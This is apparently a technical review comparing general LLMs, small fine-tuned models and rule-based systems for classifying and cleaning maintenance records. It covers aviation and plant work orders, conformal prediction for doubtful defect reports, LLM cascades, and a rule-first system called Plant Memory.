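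Suppose a mechanic wrote "Replaced #2 intake gasket". A model that proposes "Replaced #4 intake gasket" gets three of the four words right and scores 0.75 on ROUGE-1, although it would send someone to the wrong cylinder. "Installed new gasket on cylinder 2 intake" describes the correct repair but scores only 0.55. Cosine similarity and BERTScore handle synonyms better, but they are also likely to rate two sentences that differ in one digit as nearly identical. BERTScore also hardly separated good models from bad ones in the study, ranging only from 0.853 to 0.887 across all models, fine-tuned or not.

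An example from Kumar and colleagues shows how much the scores depend on style. A mechanic had replaced a damaged rocker arm and push rod on cylinder 1. GPT-4o proposed replacing both parts and named the cylinder, and its BLEU score was 0.09. The fine-tuned Gemma proposed the same repair without the cylinder number and scored 0.54. Much of the difference arose because the mechanic and Gemma wrote "&" where GPT-4o wrote "AND". Gemma had learned the log's house style from fine-tuning. Using a consistent style makes records easier to search but doesn't make a repair more likely to be right. No mechanic judged the proposed actions, so the study cannot show which model gives better advice.

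Kumar and colleagues plan to predict the problem, component and action as separate fields. That would make the output much easier to check, because a program could compare "cylinder 2" with "cylinder 4" and report a mismatch.

### Labelling records with LLMs and with older tools

*LogSyn* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and Chatterjee, 2025) gives an LLM a job more like that of a module. It used GPT-4 or Gemini to summarise the same 6,169 entries, name the failed part and assign each entry to one of eight categories. The LLM read both the problem and the action, and its prompt contained two or three worked examples.

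| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM with examples | 90.2% | 0.761 |
| LLM without examples | 89.0% | 0.689 |
| Hand-written rules and a standard language tool | 79.9% | 0.489 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 73.1% | 0.431 |

BERT is a small language model from 2018 that developers often fine-tune for classification. These figures are weaker evidence for using a general LLM alone than they would be if the labels were independent of LLMs. Gemini drafted the labels, and the researchers corrected those they thought were wrong. Any mistake they missed favours a model that makes the same mistake, which an LLM is more likely to do than BERT or a set of rules. The BERT baseline may also have been weak, because it apparently extracted names from the text and matched them to categories by similarity instead of learning the categories directly. Leaking seals and gaskets make up 56% of the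 entries, so a program that always chose that category would be 56% accurate.

Small models are not necessarily specialised, as an experiment at the University of Notre Dame shows. In *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence*, Mealey, Karr and colleagues (2025) tested 16 free tools, most of them from 2018 to 2022, on incident records from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They excluded models above 13 billion parameters and did not adapt any tool to aviation. They selected 2,748 maintenance-related records, averaging 17 words each, and labelled 100 by hand.

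One of the tools, Flair, finds names of people, places and organisations in ordinary text with an F1 score of about 0.91. On the FAA records it scored 0.42 for the kinds of name it was built to find, and 0.22 when Mealey and colleagues also counted aircraft parts, systems and failures. NLTK scored 0.27 but labelled everything it found as an organisation. REBEL, which extracts relations such as a brake being part of an aircraft, produced 181 from the 100 records, but only 30% were true. One version of PL-Marker, another relation extraction tool, found only four, all of them true. The tools did better at recognising when two phrases refer to the same thing, with F1 scores of up to 0.8, but only 18 records contained such phrases.

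Mealey and colleagues placed all 16 tools at level 1 or 2 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness. These low scores are evidence against unadapted tools, but the study does not show whether a large general LLM would do better, because it did not run one on the same records. For future work, they suggest having LLMs plan the steps and smaller specialised models carry them out.

### What general LLMs know about maintenance

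Two sets of exam questions test how far an LLM could rely on its own knowledge. In *CAMB*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs released up to July 2025 on civil aviation maintenance. The LLMs scored 57% to 69% overall on nearly 8,000 multiple-choice questions. When asked which of 27 aircraft systems a fault belonged to, they answered correctly for 62% to 84% of 100 faults. The best of eight general-purpose embedding models, which turn text into numbers for comparison, was correct for 33%.

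The LLMs did worse at deciding whether a fault description matched an entry in the fault isolation manual. The test data contained three wrong pairs for every right one, so a program that always answered "no" would score 75%. Eight of the 13 LLM configurations scored below that. A planner that chose manual entries in this way would need a separate check, such as a search for the fault code. Letting the models reason at length before answering improved their multiple-choice results only a little, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the models lacked the necessary knowledge.

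Newer models do better on a related task but have a serious weakness. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has 6,690 multiple-choice questions based on 118 rules that engineers use to monitor building equipment. Each question describes the readings that triggered a rule and asks which maintenance action fits, or which one does not. The best of 29 LLMs scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0%. When the researchers inverted the conditions so that the original answer was wrong, the best LLM still chose it 63% of the time. It seems to have recognised a familiar pattern without checking whether the condition held. Ordinary code evaluates a condition such as "temperature above 80°F" correctly every time, so that step does not need an LLM.

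### Six planted errors in maintenance logs

In an experiment at the University of Luxembourg, LLMs also failed on errors that a simple rule would catch. Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance*, simulated fleets of 210 vehicles with one repair record per vehicle. They left one record in seven clean and planted six kinds of error in equal numbers in the rest. They had seen all six kinds in a Colombian company's real logs. For each record, an LLM could query the fleet register, a catalogue of valid component names and daily odometer readings. It then had to accept the record, reject it or correct one field.

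The six LLMs all date from 2025 and range from a Nemotron model with 9 billion parameters to GPT-5. They accepted between 92.7% and 99.3% of the clean records. The table shows how often they handled each error correctly.

| Planted error | Correct response | GPT-5 | All six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test entry instead of a repair | Reject | 99.7% | 56.0–99.7% |
| Vehicle outside the fleet | Reject | 98.7% | 94.7–100% |
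| Missing value | Fill in | 100% | 0.7–100% |
| Misspelt or invalid value | Correct | 83.7% | 21.3–86.0% |
| Wrong type of vehicle identifier | Replace | 27.7% | 0–27.7% |
| Wrong end date | Correct | 0% | 0% |

Dimidov and colleagues attribute the last two results to a lack of domain knowledge, but the knowledge involved is fairly simple. In the identifier error, the licence plate field contained, for instance, a device number, and the fleet register lists both identifiers. In the date error, the odometer showed the vehicle driving while it was recorded as still in the workshop. A short program could find both errors in these simulated logs by comparing two tables.

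One fair objection to the test is that the prompt told the models to look for inconsistencies and check the tables, but not to compare the end date with the odometer. Adding that instruction might have helped the general LLM a great deal, and a current model might not need it. But anyone who can write the instruction has already worked out the rule, and code would apply it the same way every time. For future work, Dimidov and colleagues propose using fixed rules to check dates and identifiers before and after the LLM, which would mainly make repairs that depend on meaning. They also suggest fine-tuning the models on domain text.

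### Whether newer LLMs have closed the gap

No published study seems to have rerun the MaintNet benchmark with a 2026 LLM. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of text, and the results differ widely.

In some tests, compact models and general LLMs perform almost equally well. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) compares models that sort contradictions in financial reports into 11 classes. A fine-tuned model with 300 million parameters reached 61.9% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for GPT-5.4, which was given definitions and one example for each class. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored a macro-F1 of 0.845 on radiology reports, compared with 0.850 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had also supplied the training labels, so the smaller model had learned to imitate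 it.

In other tests, fine-tuned models clearly outperform general LLMs. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 0.821 at extracting relations from general text, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, all without examples in the prompt. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), frontier LLMs trailed a fine-tuned local model by 15 to 20 percentage points on a fixed scheme of 51 subcategories, and by 7.4 points on real documents. One reason was that GPT-5 returned subcategory names that were not on the list. Software that restricts the output to permitted names, much as ARID's software enforces its format, would prevent this error, but the LLM could still pick the wrong name.

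Good instructions can close much of the gap between a general LLM and fine-tuned models when a task depends on an organisation's own codes. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, GPT-5 assigned billing codes to radiology reports with an F1 score of 11.0% without examples and 58.2% with them. A group of five fine-tuned models reached 70.3%. An LLM cannot infer a hospital's coding habits without examples, and the same presumably applies to an airline's failure codes. Tests that give the LLM no examples therefore understate what a careful team could achieve with it.

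Most of these comparisons set a small model trained on many labelled examples against a large one that has seen few or none. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) also fine-tunes the large models. Before fine-tuning, the best of nine open LLMs scored 0.337 at finding medical terms in Japanese text, while two fine-tuned BERT models scored 0.836 and 0.841. Labelled examples mattered much more than size, but after fine-tuning on the same examples, all eight LLMs with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models.

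This suggests that for maintenance text, a specialised model's advantage comes mainly from a site's own labelled records. Without those records, a team would probably do better with a current LLM than with an unadapted small model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer current, so the remaining gap may be smaller than in these tests.

### Cost, local use and repeatability

A team might still prefer a small model even if it was no more accurate than a general LLM. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma in at most seven minutes on a single workstation graphics card. In the log-cleaning experiment, GPT-5 took about three hours to process 210 records and cost $5.86, or just under 3 cents per record. The open model gpt-oss-120b cost $0.18 for the same work and did nearly as well on misspelt and missing values.

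These sums matter less in maintenance than in businesses that process millions of texts a day. A site with 50,000 work orders a year would pay about $1,400 at GPT-5's rate, which is little compared with the cost of having experts label training records. Kumar and colleagues avoided the labelling cost because the log already contained the actions. For large volumes, a team can reserve the LLM for difficult cases. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) describes a classifier for survey answers that passed only its low-confidence cases to GPT-3.5, now a very old model. This combination cost 4.4% as much to run as GPT-3.5 alone.

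Confidentiality is often a stronger reason than cost to choose a small model. Mealey and colleagues excluded models above 13 billion parameters partly because such models often run on cloud services, a problem for organisations with sensitive data. That limit now looks too strict, because a compressed version of Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters can run on local hardware and scored 77.3% on *Pre-Flight* (2026), a test of aviation operations knowledge. GPT-5.5, which runs on OpenAI's servers, scored 82.7%, and experts score around 95% by an informal estimate. A company that must keep its records in-house can therefore use a fairly large LLM, unless its rules forbid pretrained models altogether, as GE's did. A small model remains the practical choice for a device with little computing power.

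Repeatability matters when investigators want to know why a system misfiled a record. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026) notes that a fine-tuned BERT classifier gives the same output for the same input, while an LLM's answers may vary even with settings meant to prevent it. A stable average can hide this variation. In the MaintNet benchmark, GPT-4o's mean ROUGE-1 score changed by only about 0.001 over three trials, but the researchers set the models to choose words partly at random, so individual answers could still differ.

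Small changes to a prompt can also alter the results. Agarwal and colleagues saw accuracy vary by 2% to 4% between prompts. In the study of heart examination reports, changing only the structure of the output template strongly affected Mistral but hardly affected GPT-OSS. A team that edits a prompt should therefore repeat its tests, as it would after retraining a module.

Small models can also give different results from one run to the next. When Mealey and colleagues ran REBEL directly, its results varied even with identical settings, although it gave consistent results inside a standard software package. Outdated software libraries made several other tools hard to run. To reproduce an old answer, a team has to preserve the model, its settings and the surrounding software. It can do this with a small model or an open LLM on its own machines, but with a hosted LLM it depends on the provider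 to keep the old version available.

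## Defect reports the small model is unsure about

A team with enough labelled records to train a small model still needs to know which of the model's answers to distrust. Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance Using Conformal Prediction*, tested a way to identify these answers on service difficulty reports. Aircraft operators and repair stations send these reports to the FAA when they discover or experience a failure (SKYbrary, *Classifying Depressurization Events in Service Difficulty Reports with Machine Learning*, 2025). The FAA offers the reports for download by year, so outsiders can check work that uses them, unlike work that uses GE's records.

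The researchers used 4,430 reports from 2021 to 2023, covering 290 combinations of aircraft make and model. Each report has a short description of the defect and a Joint Aircraft System/Component (JASC) code, which the software has to predict from the description. Some codes are far more common than others. They sorted the reports by date, trained on the oldest 70%, kept the next 10% for calibration and tested on the newest 20%, about 886 reports.

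The classifier represents each report by its words, giving more weight to those that are rare in the collection (TF-IDF), and scores every code with a linear support vector machine. The top-scoring code matched the recorded code in 50.9% of the test reports, and one of the top three matched in 68.3%. A separate search finds earlier reports with similar wording, which a reviewer can use as precedents. For 68.8% of the test reports, the ten best results included a precedent with the same code.

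A system that filed every report under its first-choice code would therefore misfile about half of them. This system instead uses conformal prediction to return a set of plausible codes, and it marks some reports for review, which is a form of abstention. It has no LLM, so the study tests a module that can decline to answer and the evidence offered to a reviewer, but it does not test a planner.

### How conformal prediction builds a set of codes

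The classifier's own probabilities are a reliable guide to doubtful answers only if it is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.9 are right. Many classifiers are overconfident. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by measuring how the classifier scored records whose answers are already known.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the conformal prediction procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a team has 99 labelled calibration records held out from the classifier's training, and accepts that the prediction set will omit the right code for 10% of new reports.

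1. For each calibration record, the software takes the probability that the classifier gave to the correct code and subtracts it from one. A record whose correct code got 0.93 has a score of 0.07, and one whose correct code got 0.05 has a score of 0.95. High scores mean bad mistakes.
2. The software sorts the scores and picks the threshold q. With n records and an allowed error of α, q is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so q is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.82.
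3. For a new report x, the software keeps every code y that would score 0.82 or less, C(x) = { y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ 0.82 }. In other words, it keeps every code with a probability of 0.18 or more.

Three invented reports show what can happen:

| New report | Classifier's probabilities | Set returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hyd pump leaking at case drain" | Hydraulic pump 0.91, hydraulic line 0.06 | Hydraulic pump |
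| "Hyd fluid found in wheel well" | Hydraulic line 0.46, gear actuator 0.31, brake 0.19 | All three |
| "Odor reported, could not duplicate" | No code above 0.15 | Empty |

The first report could proceed without further checks, and the second needs somebody to choose between three codes. The third has an empty set, which means that no code looks plausible when judged against the calibration records, so a person should read the report.

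The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new report comes from the same source as the 99 calibration records, the score of its correct code is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. In 90 of those positions, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct code. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct code, is therefore at least 90% on average. The argument does not depend on the classifier's quality, so a poor classifier has the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are too long to be much help. The score does not have to be a probability, so the method also works with a support vector machine.

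Coverage depends partly on which calibration records the team happened to draw, and "on average" includes that variation. With 99 records, the true coverage would lie between about 85% and 94% in nine draws out of ten. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 records, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

The argument fails if new reports do not resemble the calibration records. A new aircraft type, a redesigned form or a group of mechanics with their own abbreviations can all lower coverage. The drop would not be visible in the output, so the team has to label some new reports to check for it.

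### Coverage and set size on the FAA reports

Dela Peña and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage and measured 91.9%. With about 443 calibration reports, that difference could be due to chance. Every test report was newer than the calibration reports, which makes the result more useful than one from a random split. Wording and equipment had evidently not changed enough in that time to make the method fail.

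Location seems to matter more. When the researchers held out whole stations and tested on them, results tended to get worse. An airline that opens a new maintenance base should therefore not assume that the old threshold still holds there.

The sets must often have been fairly long. The top three codes included the recorded one in only 68.3% of reports, but the sets included it in 91.9%. If the sets were made up of the highest-scoring codes, as in the standard method, at least 23.6% of the test reports must have had a set of four or more codes. Such sets are still much shorter than a full list of aircraft systems and components, but a reviewer would have to choose among at least four codes for about a quarter of the reports, and possibly for many more.

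Recorded codes, like GE's labels, can be wrong. If a station habitually files brake leaks under "hydraulic line", a set that contains only that code counts as a success for a brake leak.

### Why average coverage can hide a dangerous fault

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 reports describe a cracked fitting, and that the sets contain the correct code for 900 of the other 990 reports but for none of the 10 cracks. Coverage is then exactly the promised 90%, although the system has missed every crack. This could easily happen, because a classifier trained on few reports of cracks tends to give them low probabilities, and 10 high scores among 1,000 hardly affect the threshold.

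Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to fix this by calibrating each class separately. The software calculates one threshold from the calibration records that describe cracks, another from those that describe leaks, and so on. It then tests each possible code against its own threshold. Coverage is then at least 90% for both cracks and leaks. The same approach works for groups such as stations or aircraft types.

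Finding enough rare cases is difficult. For 90% coverage, the formula requires at least 9 calibration records for each code, because with 8 the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist. It requires 19 records for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. If a code has too few records, the only safe choice is to include it in every set. The FAA study had about 443 calibration reports spread very unevenly over the codes, and many codes would probably have too few. Including them all would make every set longer and eventually useless. A team could merge rare codes into broader groups, or handle the few really dangerous faults with a separate rule that sends any report containing "crack" or "crk" to a person. That rule would also pick up "no crk fnd", but a few unnecessary reviews may be acceptable for such a fault.

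Records with several fields raise a similar problem. *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems* points out that separate 95% sets for several components do not give 95% reliability for the whole system. If a work order has four fields, each with 95% coverage, and the errors are independent, all four sets are right only 81% of the time. Errors accumulate over the steps of a longer workflow in much the same way. The hydraulic study, which uses sensor data, calibrates on the worst score across four components and ten operating cycles. A team could do the same with the worst score across the four fields of a work order, though the sets would be larger.

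### What an LLM can add on doubtful cases

A person can review doubtful records, but an LLM is cheaper and may settle many of them. We can calculate how much this helps from a few error rates. Suppose a small model labels 1,000 records. It is confident about 800 and gets 3% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 200 and would get 35% of them wrong, while an LLM would get 20% wrong.

| Who labels the 200 doubtful records | Errors among the 800 | Errors among the 200 | Total |
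| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 24 | 70 | 94 |
| LLM | 24 | 40 | 64 |

The LLM reads a fifth of the records and removes about a third of the errors. Only its error rate on the doubtful records matters, so an LLM that is worse than the small model overall can still help. Whether the team should give the LLM all 1,000 records instead depends on how well it does on the 800 easy ones. If it got 5% of those wrong, it would make 80 errors in total, and splitting the work would be better. If it got only 2% wrong, it would make 56 in total, and splitting the work would save money but produce more errors.

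With the LLMs of 2023, splitting the work between a small model and an LLM was clearly better. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, compared LLMs with small fine-tuned models at finding names, relations and events in text. The LLMs were better on samples where the small model had low confidence and worse on the rest. The researchers therefore built filter-then-rerank, a system in which the small model labels everything first. If its highest probability for a sample falls below a threshold, the LLM receives a multiple-choice question with the small model's three most probable labels and the option "none". The prompt also contains four worked examples with explanations, and the LLM explains its choice before answering.

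Passing doubtful samples to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, raised F1 by an average of 2.4 points over the small model alone. The system passed on only 0.5% to 10% of the samples, so it cost 80% to 90% less than having the LLM process every sample. In event detection, GPT-4 raised F1 on the passed-on samples from 31.1 to 57.9. But InstructGPT lowered F1 on doubtful names from 31.4 to 28.3, so the gain depends on the task and the LLM.

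Ma, Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one by one. Letting GPT-4 choose from all the labels instead of a shortlist lowered F1 by about one point or less. When they then sent it every sample instead of only the hard ones, F1 fell from 62.4 to 12.5 for names and from 66.5 to 5.4 for events. Most easy samples are phrases that contain no name or event, but the LLMs tended to find one anyway. In maintenance text, an LLM with this tendency might report a fault in "seal checked, serviceable". A current LLM would probably do much better, but a team should still test it on records that contain no fault.

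### Unfamiliar words and the choice of threshold

Maintenance text is full of misspellings and local names. *LinkNER* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that passing doubtful cases to a general model helps most with words that were not in the small model's training data. In the experiment, a small model found names in a sentence and gave each an uncertainty score. Names that scored above a threshold went to GPT-3.5, which assigned each a type, such as "person" or "location". The researchers set the threshold at the level of uncertainty where GPT-3.5 began to do better than the small model on validation data.

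The largest gain in F1 was 1.51 points on ordinary news text, 3.04 points when the researchers put spelling mistakes into the names, 8.34 points on biomedical text, and 21.30 points on social media posts full of unfamiliar names. On the biomedical text, GPT-3.5 alone scored only 41.25, the best small model scored 78.47, and the two together scored 86.81. GPT-3.5 was poor at finding biomedical names but useful for classifying those the small model had found.

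The measure of uncertainty strongly affects how many names go to the LLM. The best biomedical result required sending it 52.58% of the names. Another version ran the small model several times with random parts switched off and averaged the uncertainty over the runs. It sent only 6.33% of the names to the LLM and still gained 5.54 points. A team that pays for every LLM call, or has a person check every LLM answer, might well prefer the second version.

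In both systems, the LLM receives only what the small model passes to it. If LinkNER's small model misses a name entirely, GPT-3.5 never classifies it. In a work order, a failed part that the module did not recognise as a part would be missed in the same way.

### Newer systems for logs and clinical notes

*AdaptiveLog* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to logs from software and network devices, which are technical text written mostly by machines. A small model reads each log entry, and an LLM takes over when the small model is uncertain. The system also keeps a collection of the small model's past mistakes, each with an LLM's analysis of what went wrong, and adds those similar to the current entry to the prompt. Compared with sending everything to the LLM, this cut LLM costs by 73% and gave better results. A maintenance team could build the same kind of collection from the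 corrections engineers make at sign-off.

The FAA study's conformal sets could also serve as shortlists for an LLM. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson, 2025) evaluates such a system, CICLe, which other work had first tested on food recall reports. A simple word-frequency classifier produces a set of labels with 95% coverage. If the set contains one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise an LLM chooses from the set, with two examples of each candidate in the prompt. The researchers tested CICLe on news, encyclopedia entries, questions and online comments, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

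CICLe beat its own classifier throughout. On the three balanced collections, it did about as well as the same LLM given well-chosen examples of every label, but with shorter prompts. Its clearest advantage was on comments sorted into 27 very unevenly distributed emotions, where the small Llama model with a shortlist often beat the large one without a shortlist. Fault codes are also numerous and unevenly distributed, so this is the most encouraging of the four results for maintenance, although nobody seems to have tried CICLe on work orders.

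Other signals can supplement the small model's confidence. In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) trained a second small model to predict when a fine-tuned BERT model would be wrong, using the BERT model's probabilities and features of the text such as length and certain key words. They sent cases with a high predicted risk of error to GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap member of the GPT-5 family.

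| Task | BERT alone | GPT-5-nano alone | Combined | Passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the sentence report a drug side effect? | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.928 | 7.0% |
| Did the treatment work, do harm or neither? | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.980 | 16.8% |

The scores are F1. In the first task, the LLM did much worse than BERT overall but still helped, because the two models made different mistakes. BERT missed side effects that were stated cautiously, such as stomach discomfort "which may be related to the medication". GPT-5-nano found more of the real side effects but also raised more false alarms. A mechanic's "poss seal leak" is similarly cautious.

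These gains are uncertain. A plain confidence threshold reached 0.921 in the first task and 0.971 in the second, and Kondadadi and Ortega acknowledge that differences below 0.01 may not be significant with so few test cases. The second task had only 279 test cases, on which the combined system made 4 errors and GPT-5-nano alone made about 9. Two other LLMs supplied the labels for that task, and the researchers discarded the 16% of cases on which the two disagreed. Many of those were probably the ambiguous cases that matter most for testing a system designed to handle doubt.

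A team can also use an LLM to train the small model and then run the small model alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026) describes a compact model that learned from a large one to extract data from heart scan reports. It runs offline and attaches a confidence estimate to its output, and it extracted 99.65% of the data correctly. When a small model is this accurate, sending the few doubtful values to a person may be simpler than maintaining a link to an LLM.

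### Confident mistakes

In the example with 1,000 records, 24 of the 64 remaining errors are among the 800 records that the LLM never receives. Even a perfect LLM, or a perfect human reviewer who read only the doubtful records, would leave those 24 errors. They are also harder to notice later because they have high confidence scores.

Filter-then-rerank depends on low confidence being a good sign of error, and Ma, Cao and colleagues call the assumption that their small models are well calibrated "obviously imperfect". Kondadadi and Ortega sorted the errors left in their side-effect task into three kinds. In 19 cases, both models were wrong. In 11, BERT was right, but the system passed the case to the LLM, which got it wrong. In the other 6, the system failed to flag BERT's mistake. The exact counts are doubtful because they add up to 36, while the reported accuracy of 95.8% on 500 cases implies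 21 errors. But all three kinds of error can be expected in any system of this type.

Conformal prediction doesn't remove confident mistakes either. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 reports get a set with one code and 400 get a longer set, and that 380 of the longer sets (95%) contain the correct code. For 90% coverage overall, only 520 of the 600 single-code sets need to be correct, so 80 of them (13%) can be wrong. A system that accepts every single-code set, as CICLe does, would misfile those 80 reports without any further check. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would expose the problem.

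A team can catch some high-confidence mistakes with checks that don't use the confidence score. In the fire-water pump example, the asset register would have ruled out "mechanical seal" even if the module had given it a score of 0.99. A second reader can also help, and Plant Memory lowers its confidence in a record when its two readers disagree. To estimate how many mistakes these checks miss, someone has to review a random sample of the high-confidence answers. A sample of 100 from the 800 should contain about 3 errors. That sample would be too small to distinguish a 3% error rate from 5%, but large enough to show a problem if a new aircraft type had raised the rate to 15%.

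Such a sample, combined with a random sample of the doubtful records, can also provide fresh calibration data. If the team calibrated only on labelled doubtful records, the data would contain too many hard cases, making the threshold too lenient and the sets larger than necessary.

The LLM's answers also need checking, and its own confidence is a weak guide to which are correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well various signals separate an LLM's correct diagnoses from its errors. On one set of clinical cases, the LLM's probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.760, and a measure based on consistency reached only 0.584, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Another method reached 0.923 by having the LLM write imaginary case descriptions for each possible diagnosis and comparing them with the real case. This takes many more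 LLM calls, which may be practical for the small share of records that the first model passes on.

### When the right answer is not on the list

A shortlist keeps the LLM from inventing codes, but it also sets an upper limit on accuracy. If the list lacks the correct code for 30 of the 200 doubtful records, the LLM will get those 30 wrong, however capable it is. A newer model could then fix only the other 10 of its 40 errors.

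If an LLM had to choose from the classifier's top three codes, as in filter-then-rerank, it could match the recorded code in at most 68.3% of the FAA test reports. Using the conformal sets would raise that limit to 91.9%, but the LLM would have more codes to choose between, and about 72 of the 886 reports would still have no correct option. Retrieved precedents might reveal some of the missing codes, but the search might miss them too, because it and the classifier both rely on the words that reports have in common and are both likely to fail on an unusual description.

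A maintenance system needs a separate option for "the right code is not listed", because the "none" option in filter-then-rerank means that the phrase is not a name or an event at all. When the LLM chooses this separate option, the record should go to a person, along with any code that the LLM suggests from outside the list. The person can treat that code as a suggestion from an untested source, while the team's measured error rates still apply to the codes on the list.

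## Plant Memory: rules read first and an LLM reads second

In the systems above, an LLM reads only the records that a small model is unsure about, and its answer replaces the small model's. In *Plant Memory*, developed by Akash Raj of the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, the LLM reads every record, but its answer carries much less weight. Raj wrote rules that read each work order first, and the LLM reads it separately. If the two disagree, the system keeps the rules' answer and moves it up the list for a person to check.

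Raj published the system in October 2026. It processes maintenance records exported from SAP, a business software package. Its design is based on a month of real records from a rice-processing plant. The steps are fixed, so no LLM plans them. A general LLM can query the finished results, but Raj did not measure how well it does this.

### How the rules read a work order

The export has one row for each material the storeroom issued, so a single repair may fill several rows. SAP cuts descriptions off at 40 characters, and a typical one is "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng". Some orders also have a remark in a mix of English and Hindi, such as "grease nahi tha, brg jam" (there was no grease and the bearing jammed). Most orders give no root cause. The work types are unreliable because staff filed some bearing replacements as preventive maintenance and similar jobs as corrective.

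Suppose this description and this remark belong to the same order. The software first merges the order's rows and expands the abbreviations with a table written for the plant, so "parb" becomes "parboiling" and "brg" becomes "bearing". It then looks for the asset. The best evidence is a location code that matches the plant's register. Without one, the software searches the text for the longest matching name or nickname, here "dryer elevator", and uses "parboiling" to confirm the area of the plant. It removes the asset's name before looking for components. Otherwise, it would treat "Hodi belt conv", the name of a conveyor, as a job on a belt.

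For the remaining fields, the software checks the coded SAP columns first, then the remark, the description and finally the list of issued materials. For example, it takes "bearing" from the text and checks whether the storeroom issued one. It looks for root causes only in the cause column and the remark, because a word like "stone" in a description usually names a component. A failure mode must suit the component, so "belt slippage" requires a belt. If the text names no failure mode, the software fills in the usual one for that component and marks it as inferred.

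Each route to an answer has a fixed confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Location code matches the asset register | 0.98 |
| Coded SAP column matches the vocabulary | 0.95 |
| Component in the text, confirmed by an issued part | 0.92 |
| Asset name in the text, with a matching plant area | 0.85 |
| Asset name in the text, without a plant area | 0.80 |
| Component in the text only, or in the materials only | 0.75 |
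| Usual failure mode for the component, with no words to support it | 0.55 |
| Approximate match to an asset name | 0.45 |

Raj describes the confidences as calibrated but reports no test of this. They are useful for deciding what to check first but lack the kind of statistical guarantee that conformal prediction gives.

### Storing the evidence with each statement

Plant Memory stores every extracted statement, such as "this order has the failure mode bearing wear", as a separate fact. With each fact, it keeps the confidence, the method that produced the statement, the field it came from and the exact words. Each fact also has a status, which starts as "proposed" and changes to "verified" or "rejected" when someone reviews it. Plant Memory records the reviewer's name and the time. Nobody can edit the original SAP rows.

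When the software rebuilds its facts, it keeps a reviewer's decision only if the extracted value is unchanged. For example, if a new rule changes "bearing wear" to "seal leakage", the reviewer's approval of "bearing wear" does not carry over to the new value.

Stored evidence makes a mistake easier to find, but somebody still has to look for it. In *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026) extracted facts from 100 scientific texts with GPT-5 and compared several ways of admitting them to a database. Attaching source passages and checking each fact for support barely changed the F1 score, from 0.106 to 0.107. Adding a reviewer that could reject facts raised it to 0.143, and reviewers for separate subject areas, which could also revise facts, raised it to 0.156. Those reviewers were LLMs, whereas Plant Memory leaves verification to people.

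### Merging the two readings

The LLM has to choose its answers from the plant's vocabulary, state a confidence for each field and quote the words it relied on. If the text clearly describes something the vocabulary lacks, the LLM can answer "other" and give the phrase. A system needs this separate option when the right code may not be on the list.

The software then merges the two readings. If they disagree, the rule value stands and loses 0.15, though its confidence cannot fall below 0.3. If they agree, the new confidence is

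min(0.93, max(c_LLM, c_rule) + 0.07),

where c_LLM and c_rule are the confidences of the two readings. Values from coded SAP columns always win, and agreement raises them to 0.97. Some invented cases show the effect:

| Rules | LLM | Stored result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bearing, 0.75 | Sprocket, 0.90 | Bearing, 0.60 |
| Replace, 0.80 | Replace, 0.70 | Replace, 0.87 |
| Bearing wear, 0.55 | Bearing wear, 0.90 | Bearing wear, 0.93 |
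| No symptom | Abnormal noise, 0.90 | Abnormal noise, 0.70 |
| No component | V-belt, 0.90 | No component |

In the bearing case, the system adds a note that the LLM suggested "sprocket". The reviewer now sees this fact before any undisputed fact with a score of 0.75. The score would drop by the same amount if the LLM had been only moderately confident.

The LLM may fill an empty failure mode, root cause, action or symptom field with a confidence of at most 0.70, but it may never fill an empty component field. This restriction has little effect, because the rules found a component in 98.7% of the test orders that had one.

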